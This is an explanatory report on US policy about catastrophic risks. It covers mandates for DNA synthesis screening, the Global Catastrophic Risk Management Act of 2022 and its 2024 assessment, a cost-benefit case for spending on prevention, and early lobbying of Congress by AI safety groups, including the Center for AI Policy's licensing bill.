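Companies began screening before any government told them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private developers produced screening software after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and that the first federal guidance, which was voluntary, followed in 2010. The leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared protocol, partly to stop customers refused by one company from going to another.

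Compliance outside that group is patchy. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. However, a briefing by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group in Washington, cites tests in which several American companies were willing to ship fragments of tightly controlled viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

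### What a mandate would add

The US government has so far used its science funding to promote DNA screening. Under the 2024 framework, institutions with federal money had to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stronger replacement within 90 days, but it did not come out until 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the replacement's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

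Under the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, recipients of federal life-science funding may buy only from certified suppliers. A supplier must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that verified software has not cleared, apart from limited offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

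These terms are much stricter than voluntary practice, so a law would add less than advocates could claim in 2023. The remaining gap is still large, because the policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and someone planning an attack would have no reason to seek it. A supplier with only private customers can legally skip screening, and a future president can rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

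Many DNA companies want a screening mandate because it would apply to every supplier in the American market. Screening costs money and loses orders, and a competitor that skips it may pick those orders up. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers would have to follow the rules to keep selling to these customers, so an American law could affect perhaps half of global orders. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that large companies can absorb the costs more easily than small ones, and that the rules could protect incumbents.

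### The bills and their supporters

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. The 18 are reports, letters, executive documents and bills. The only statute on their list is a 2022 California law about the state's public universities.

Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, proposed mandatory screening in 2023. Their bill died when that Congress ended. In April 2024 ten members of Congress, five from each party, wrote to the White House in favour of screening requirements, and the federal framework appeared 19 days later. The letter had little effect on the framework, because an executive order of October 2023 had already led officials to prepare it.

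The main proposal now is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private companies. It would direct the Department of Commerce to write the rules, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also give NIST a place to test biosecurity tools, and require the executive branch to review its scattered powers over biological risks and begin to fix the gaps.

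| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PREVENT Pandemics Act | New White House pandemic office and other public health reforms | Law since December 2022 |
| Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act | Renews programmes that expired in 2023 | Introduced in the House on 24 November 2026 |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (Eshoo and Markey) | Mandatory screening | Died in January 2025 |
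| H.R. 3029 (Salinas and McCormick) | Research and standards for screening, with no mandate | Passed the House on 20 July 2026; still needs the Senate |
| S. 3741 (Cotton and Klobuchar) | Mandatory screening | Before the Senate Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 10197 | House bill on the security of DNA synthesis | Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 31 August 2026 |

H.R. 3029, the bill that has advanced furthest, imposes the fewest requirements. It would authorise $5 million a year for five years for NIST to improve screening methods and bring companies, universities and nonprofits together to agree on good practice. The Republican who managed the debate assured the House that the bill created no new regulatory regime. It could still make a later screening mandate more effective, because a mandate would achieve little if nobody could test whether the software catches dangerous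 orders.

Supporters of S. 3741 include research groups that work on catastrophic risk and companies the bill would regulate. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it (Rocco, *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*) and wrote a two-page brief on the subject. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also endorsed it (*NTI Endorses Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which has long received money from Open Philanthropy, praised the sponsors. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the bill (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*). Sen. Tom Cotton listed Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the endorsers. Endorsing a bill takes much less work than lobbying for it, so the number of endorsements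 is weak evidence of how hard each group has pushed.

The heads of the largest AI companies joined the campaign in June 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening. Two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter, according to Quartz (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Fortune* that the signatories' own technology had helped to create the threat. The request would also place little burden on their companies, since the new duties would fall on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers.

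No mandate has passed yet, despite backing from both parties, the industry and the AI companies. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the delay to a Congress that enacts very few bills and to disputes between committees over who is in charge. As in 2021, nearly everyone approves but few legislators make the subject a priority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative now wants the sponsors to merge the Senate and House mandates into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress.

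### Stopping a bill in California

Biosecurity groups sometimes lobby against proposed laws. 1Day Sooner began in 2020 as an organisation for people willing to be deliberately infected in vaccine trials, and later took up other ways of fighting disease. One was far-ultraviolet light, which kills airborne microbes at wavelengths that barely penetrate human skin. Lamps that emit it might protect people in offices and schools from a new virus before a vaccine exists. They also produce small amounts of ozone, which irritates the lungs.

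In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1308, which would have tightened the state's limit on ozone from indoor air cleaners. 1Day Sooner campaigned against the bill because it feared that the stricter limit would in practice keep far-ultraviolet lamps out of the state. SB 1308 did not become law, and 1Day Sooner says it helped to stop the bill.

That account comes from an interested party, and many Californian bills fail for unrelated reasons. It is still plausible, because opponents can stop a bill at any stage, while its supporters must get it through committees and floor votes in two chambers and then avoid a veto. A small group that follows an obscure technical bill closely may also be the only one to tell legislators about a side effect. But the ozone was a genuine health concern, so whether 1Day Sooner helped Californians depends on how much ozone the lamps add to a real room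 and how much infection they prevent there.

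## The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed. The Act put two terms from existential-risk research into the US Code. It requires federal agencies to assess the danger of a global catastrophe and plan for one. It places no duties on companies and, unlike the $30 billion pandemic proposal, required almost no money.

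Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the bill on 23 June 2022. Peters, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, and Portman was its senior Republican. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 3 August. Michael McCaul, a Republican, had introduced a House version a few days earlier, but according to ProPublica's *H.R.8574* it got no further than referral to committees.

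### What the sponsors proposed

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) contains both the original text and the committee's rewrite. The original defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale". Its definition of existential risk is narrower than the field's usual one. Bostrom or Ord would call a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow an existential catastrophe, but under the bill it would be at most a global catastrophic one.

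The bill's examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". It never mentions AI, but the sponsors clearly had it in mind. When the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved the bill, its press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, warned of "AI systems gone awry". In it, Portman said COVID-19 had proved that the country was unready for deadly risks, and he gave runaway uses of AI as another example.

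The original bill set out a sequence of duties:

1. Within 90 days, the president would set up a committee of senior officials from across the government.
2. Within a year, the president would send Congress an assessment, including expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years.
3. Within another 180 days, the president would report on whether the government could keep working through such a catastrophe.
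4. Also within a year of the bill's passage, the president would produce a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, such as food, water and shelter, with a plan for carrying it out 90 days later.
5. Within a year of that plan, the Department of Homeland Security would test it in a national exercise, and the president would then report on the results.

The strategy had to assume that power, communications and financial systems would be down, that state and local governments would barely function, and that the armed forces would be fighting a war or otherwise unable to help. Unlike most disaster plans, it could not rely on help from outside the affected area.

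### What Congress changed

The committee's rewrite in August required the assessment to be repeated every ten years and moved the civilian strategy into existing federal disaster plans. A larger change had been made by October, when the text appeared in the Congressional Record (2022) as part of a proposed amendment to the defence bill and the list of sections no longer included the new interagency committee. The final law, in the U.S. Code, gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

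| | Introduced in June 2022 | Enacted in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The president, with a new interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, in coordination with other agencies |
| Assessment | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Keeping the government running | Separate report | No separate report |
| Strategy for civilians | Stand-alone document, due within a year | An annex to each federal interagency disaster plan, with no date in the clause that requires it |
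| National exercise | Within a year of the implementation plan | Within a year of the annex |

Removing the committee probably weakened the law. The committee, co-chaired by the president's representative, could have pressed other departments to take part, whereas FEMA has to ask them as an equal and mainly responds to disasters rather than preventing them. The law also dropped the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve from the list of officials to consult. But its recurring assessment gives advocates a fixed occasion to raise the subject again, which the original bill did not.

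Some definitions also changed. The enacted definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" no longer mentions extinction and includes the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". An agency could therefore meet many of the law's requirements with the kind of planning it already does for a long blackout.

### Why the defence act carried the bill

The bill would almost certainly have failed on its own. ProPublica's *S.4488* shows that it reached the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for a vote, on 13 December 2022. That Congress had only about three weeks left, and the Senate never voted on the separate bill. Instead, it became a few pages of the annual defence act, which the president signed on 23 December.

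Members of Congress treat the defence act as one of the very few bills they have to pass each year. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2023 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that the two chambers had agreed on one for the 62nd year in a row. A small measure included in the act needs no separate floor time. Opponents can fight the measure while the text is being negotiated, but after that they must oppose the whole act to stop it, and the president can't veto a single section.

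This route suits a bill that costs little and threatens nobody powerful. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), includes a finding by the Congressional Budget Office that the bill would cause no direct spending and impose no mandates on companies or states. The office did not estimate what agencies would spend on carrying it out. A bill that a large industry opposed would have had a harder time, because a determined objector can get an item removed during negotiations.

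This route has a drawback for advocates because most members who voted for the defence act were voting on the military. Their votes don't show that Congress as a whole had come to worry about human extinction, and few members would have had a reason to check later whether FEMA was doing the work.

### Who lobbied, and whether it mattered

The best-documented lobbying for the Act was by the Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk, whose name is typical of a 501(c)(4). ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* lists no bills other than the Senate and House versions of this one. The group's filings name four lobbyists, a team well suited to a bill about FEMA with a Republican lead sponsor. Natalie Enclade had been FEMA's director of individual and community preparedness and had also worked on loan to the Senate committee that handled the bill. Ryan Berger had been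 a senior aide to Republican senators, and Andy Keiser had run the office of a Republican congressman.

ProPublica's page does not give any sums or say what the lobbyists asked for. They may have helped write the text, found the House sponsor or got the bill into the defence act, or they may have lobbied for something Portman and Peters were going to do anyway.

Other groups commented publicly on the bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* praises it as a first step towards a national preparedness plan, and points to the stakes in response to the complaint that it would create needless bureaucracy. The essay misnames the bill the "Global Catastrophic Risk Preparedness Act". The sponsors' press releases also got the name wrong, using "Mitigation" in place of "Management". The essay doesn't ask readers to contact their senators, so it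 is probably not grassroots lobbying under the tax rules, and it doesn't mention meetings with congressional staff.

The advocacy group Humanity Forward is even harder to connect with the Act. Humanity Forward's *Global Catastrophic Risk* says the group is "exploring work" to help Congress make progress on the subject, and discusses AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, but does not mention the bill.

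The bill's record contains clearer evidence of research being used than of lobbying. To explain why the bill was needed, the committee's report cites a 2021 study by the Global Challenges Foundation, which works on catastrophic risks, and a forecast by the US intelligence community. But the report dates from December 2022 and the senators had introduced the bill in June, so the citation shows only what staff used to justify it. None of this evidence can show that any outside group caused the law. COVID-19, two willing committee leaders and a defence bill to attach it to could explain its passage without outside influence.

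### The 2024 assessment

The law set a deadline of 23 December 2023 for the first report. The department commissioned it from a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for the government. Pielke (2024) wrote in *Global Existential Risks* on 13 November 2024 that the department had published the report two weeks earlier, which would make it about ten months late.

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing work rather than producing new estimates. They ran keyword searches in research databases, read unclassified studies of six hazards, and summarised the findings on likelihood, consequences and possible remedies. They interpreted the law's vague term "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology.

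| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Expected change over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Up, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so | Up |
| Pandemics | Human behaviour raises it | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered diseases | Up |
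| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Up |
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide hits roughly every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation | Steady or down |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption roughly every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; poor on timing and global effects | Steady or down |

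The Act requires expert estimates of the total risk over 30 years (U.S. Code, *Report required*). For natural hazards, the rates in the table imply a 30-year risk of about 0.2% for a supereruption and about 3 in a million for a large asteroid or comet. No comparable figure exists for AI or engineered pandemics, the two dangers that Ord ranks highest. Willis and colleagues devoted a section to explaining why they did not focus on probabilities, and their summary gives no combined estimate.

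That caution is defensible, since putting a single number for AI risk in a federal report would have made a guess look official. But advocates might have hoped for more. They could now cite a government-commissioned report for the claim that catastrophic risk is rising, but not for how large the risk is.

The assessment goes further than the Act on remedies. Its table of options for reducing AI risk includes pausing development until safety protocols exist, though it does not recommend this. Its recommendations are much milder: more federal research, more international discussion, and plans and strategies where there is enough evidence to support them. According to the assessment, there is very little such evidence for AI.

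Willis and colleagues describe their work as a foundation for the Act's other duties, which include the annex on civilians' basic needs and the exercise to test it. Under the U.S. Code, the exercise is due a year after the annex, so a late annex also delays the exercise. The Act also requires recommendations to Congress, which does not have to follow them. The reporting duty was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Report Required*, and the next full assessment is due by December 2033.

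### The case for spending without longtermism

To decide how much to spend on prevention, a government needs numerical estimates of the risk, which the assessment left out. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take published estimates and apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. They conclude that the government should spend far more on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

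They want to replace a common longtermist argument, which holds that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Many people reject that premise. The argument would also justify very heavy taxes today for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, and voters would not accept those taxes.

They define a global catastrophe much more strictly than the Act does, as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The calculation follows.

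The risk estimate uses Ord's figures of a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI over the next century, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over ten decades, this is about 1.85% per decade. Since such an event would kill at least 5 in every 9 people, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

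Their programme includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The costs add up to $319.6 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of the money is for pandemics, with about $10 billion each for AI and nuclear risk.

They estimate the benefit by assuming that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. This would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. US agencies price such reductions using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. The lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is about $7 million. At that value, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion,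 or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test, with $646 billion of benefits for $400 billion of costs. That is about $1,960 of benefits per American for $1,210 of costs. About 80% of the benefit goes to people already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk is more realistic. With that figure, a statistical life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

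### How far the numbers can bend

The risk estimates are the most obvious thing to criticise. They come largely from people who study existential risk because they think it is high, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative. They also note that machine learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording of a question changed slightly. Bliss's warning that such estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude applies here.

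On the cautious assumptions, which value a life at $7 million and use a 7% discount rate, the programme breaks even if it cuts the decade's risk by about 0.062 percentage points. On the central assumptions of $11.8 million and 3%, the break-even cut is about 0.025 percentage points. The lower the true risk, the larger the share of it the programme would have to remove to break even.

| True risk this decade | Share to remove, cautious values | Share to remove, central values |
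|---|---|---|
| 1.85%, as Shulman and Thornley assume | 3% | 1% |
| 0.185%, ten times lower | 33% | 13% |
| 0.0185%, a hundred times lower | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

So the case for the programme holds even if the risk estimates are much too high, but only if the programme works well. If the estimates are a hundred times too high, the case fails even if the programme removes all the risk, assuming its only benefit is preventing these enormous catastrophes.

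The assumption that spending lowers the risk has less support. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 points with a thought experiment in which the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds that fit the current evidence. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but nobody can test whether the programme meets it. They accept that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures. Some spending could also do harm. Research on dangerous viruses, for instance, might help to design vaccines but also cause the kind of leak it was meant to guard against.

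Another problem with treating the programme as a single package is that a few good items could make up for several bad ones. The AI research costs so little that, on the cautious values, it would break even if it cut the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. The national wastewater system, at about $122 billion, would have to cut risk by roughly twelve times as much. A legislator could reasonably accept the whole argument and fund only the cheapest parts.

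Shulman and Thornley's second argument for the pandemic measures is the most persuasive part of the case because it doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. If such a pandemic costs $16 trillion, as estimated for COVID-19, cutting that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. The argument still depends on the programme preventing one such pandemic in five. They think this is easily achievable but don't show how.

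### What they ask of longtermists

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept cost-benefit analysis as a limit on what they ask of governments, both in private and in public. They argue that other citizens would otherwise have good reason to fear that longtermists in power would sacrifice people alive today for the sake of future generations. Longtermists would give up little by agreeing, because the measures that reduce extinction risk most cheaply also save many lives soon, and each additional dollar achieves less.

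Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would mainly benefit later generations. Longtermists should first persuade the public to support such projects. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for them, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

The proposal suits agencies better than it suits Congress. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, but most of this programme needs appropriations, which Congress can refuse whatever the ratio of benefits to costs. Shulman and Thornley recognise that politicians have little incentive to act, and hope that altruists will campaign for the programme. They cite the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as a promising sign, but they describe the Senate committee's version, which included an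 interagency committee that Congress left out of the version it passed.

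## AI safety groups begin lobbying Congress, 2023 to 2025

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, members of Congress could try the kind of capable AI system that advocates had mostly asked them to imagine. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused.

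That May, the Center for AI Safety asked for much less in a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Top executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic signed it, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. The statement named no policy, so signing it left them free to oppose any bill.

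Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, also signed. By 2024 he co-chaired the House task force on AI, but he saw no case for immediate legislation on the most advanced models. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he told Politico, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*.

Other interests were quicker to lobby the federal government on AI. Raw Story counted 129 organisations doing so in the first quarter of 2023 and 323 in the third. Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran the Center for AI Policy, thinks the AI safety movement wasted an opportunity in spring 2023. Congress was alarmed, Green-Lowe wrote in a 2025 funding appeal, but the movement had no concrete policy to offer and no network to promote one.

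### The Horizon fellows

The movement had some people inside congressional offices, though not as lobbyists. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was its first funder.

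In October 2023 the news site Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for his AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before building advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

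Federal law allows nonprofits to pay these fellows' salaries, as older programmes run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science do. Because a fellow works for the senator, the money would not normally appear in a lobbying report.

Two ethics specialists told Bordelon that the arrangement let a funder's priorities into Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that looked independent.

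Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview.

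Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, which made Horizon's independence harder to judge. Even without giving fellows instructions, a funder can affect what senators hear by paying for experts in one subject and leaving other subjects to other donors.

Critics also complained that talk of extinction crowded out harms already occurring. The AI researcher Deborah Raji cited problems with bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped to write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would focus on AI only once and use that chance on "speculative science fiction". A spokesman for the think tank RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded, answered that analysts could study both kinds of risk at the same time.

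Later events gave this complaint little support. According to Roll Call, Schumer's May 2024 road map for AI legislation and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk just once. One of the few AI-related laws that Congress passed, which President Trump signed in May 2025, dealt with sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes.

The critics also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Levine said the rules would burden only the developers of the most dangerous systems and so help smaller rivals.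 Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work.

Both arguments about licensing could be right, because a large company can bear most of the cost of a rule and still benefit if the rule keeps newcomers out. But the companies disagreed about licences. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt them, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed them as "picking winners".

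Bordelon showed that the fellows had access, but not that they had changed a bill. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing, and Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised its fellow. In the clearest example of attempted influence, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, wrote a licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients of one email to keep the document off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said that this was because the draft was not final, and that the $15 million RAND had received from Open Philanthropy that year had not influenced its recommendations.

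The criticism appeared again, this time from the political right, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* linked the fellows to the dispute over restricting chip exports to China.

### The first registrations

Two AI safety groups, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, registered to lobby in late 2023. Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that each spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying in the fourth quarter. The Center for AI Safety lobbied through its Action Fund, which Cause IQ lists as formed in July 2023 with total expenses of $139,139 that year. Lobbying therefore probably accounted for most of the fund's spending.

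Critics called the new lobbying a smokescreen, for much the same reasons they had objected to the fellowships. But the lobbying was easier to scrutinise than the fellowships, because the groups now had to file quarterly disclosure reports.

The largest technology companies spent far more than the safety groups, though they lobbied on many subjects besides AI. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Meta spent $5.1 million, Google $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million in the third quarter of 2023. Younger AI companies spent only slightly more than the safety groups, or even less. Anthropic, which had registered to lobby that year, spent at least $50,000 that quarter. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen strongly opposes AI regulation, spent $120,000. OpenAI spent $380,000 in all of 2023, according to the Center for AI Policy.

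For a few months, two small nonprofits spent about as much on lobbying as some of the companies they wanted Congress to regulate. But corporations and allied trade groups had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*.

The Center for AI Policy at first had little legislation to lobby for. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* shows only one bill on one of the group's early filings, the AI Labeling Act, which concerned labels on AI-generated content. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had published a one-page framework for licensing in September 2023 but no bill to go with it, so the group wrote one.

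### A licensing bill, and a narrower one

The first version appeared in April 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*. It would have created a federal agency to regulate AI systems according to how dangerous they were, in roughly these steps:

1. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 calculations would normally count as "low-concern", and its developer would have no duties.
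2. Above that line, the developer would register a training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any of a list of benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report it.
3. A "high-concern" system, meaning one with dangerous abilities or close to the frontier, would need four permits. They covered the hardware, the training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its release to users. A substantial change would require a new application.
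4. Three officials chosen at random would rule on each application, normally within 60 days. A rejected developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts.
5. The agency would later define an "extremely high-concern" category and decide what its developers had to prove before release.

Under the bill, developers of narrow tools such as weather forecasting or fraud detection could use a form of less than two pages. Developers of other systems would be liable for harm even if they could not have foreseen it. Someone who trained a system after the agency had refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. The president could declare an AI emergency and, while it lasted, seize model weights and halt AI development in general. The emergency would need approval from Congress only if it lasted more than a year.

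Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means requiring the government's permission to speak or publish. The objection was serious because US courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, but it was unclear how a court would rule.

Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's basic ideas, so his criticisms are harder to attribute to hostility. He thought the 10^24 threshold was too low; President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set its main reporting threshold a hundred times higher. He also disliked that permit applications would be scored partly on the applicant's reputation, because officials could use the scoring to favour insiders or punish a company that had annoyed them. A developer that published its model's weights could hardly qualify for a permit, since it could not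 later withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Mowshowitz thought this followed logically from taking the danger seriously, and he expected advocates of open models to fight the bill whatever its wording.

He also found something like a drafting error. Training a model after being refused permission was a felony, but using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for permission was only a misdemeanour, which gave a reckless developer a reason not to apply.

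The group published a narrower version in April 2025, after Republicans had won the White House and both chambers of Congress (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Green-Lowe says he wanted a scheme that Republicans could accept, with more private auditing and less bureaucracy.

| | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Some duties from 10^24 training calculations; permits for high-concern systems | The largest general-purpose systems; developers who spend under $1 billion on training are exempt |
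| Who judges safety | Panels of officials, helped by private evaluators | Private auditors, with a small federal office reviewing their work |
| Permits | Hardware, training, weights and release | Release, after an audit |
| Liability | Strict, with private lawsuits and possible punitive damages | A standard of care; private lawsuits only for groups with at least $1 billion in damage |
| Emergency powers | Broad presidential powers for up to a year | Set procedures, with compensation for innocent parties |

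Only a handful of developers spent a billion dollars, so exempting those that spent less addressed the complaint that the rules would crush small companies. But the exemption used cost as a measure of danger, so a cheaper model with the same abilities would have escaped the audits. The private auditors also had a reason to be lenient if they hoped to be hired again, a problem familiar from finance. To address this, the group proposed letting the federal office block a release when it found an audit inadequate.

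Even after these changes, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* describes the bill as something like the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". The same page offers three "bite-sized" policies for offices that find the bill too ambitious. Green-Lowe never tried to persuade Congress to back a pause. He thought a global moratorium would probably work better than audits if governments could enforce one, but congressional staff responded to the idea with blank stares and quickly ended the meeting.

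### What 406 meetings achieved

The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It later hired people with political experience, including Brian Waldrip, a former aide to a Republican congressman, and Kate Forscey, who had advised Anna Eshoo, the Democrat behind the 2023 bill on gene synthesis screening. It reached its full size of ten only in January 2025.

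Green-Lowe describes the work as mostly routine. The staff tried to get a half-hour meeting about once a quarter with the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. To meet others, they held drinks evenings and panel discussions on subjects that congressional staff already cared about, such as AI in music or education. They wrote opinion articles partly because an aide who had seen the group's name in the news was more likely to accept a meeting. Many aides had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. Aides often asked what other groups thought of a policy, since few offices want to back a bill that looks likely to fail.

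In February 2025 the group brought teams from 14 universities to Congress to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI. Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. The group planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn but closed before then.

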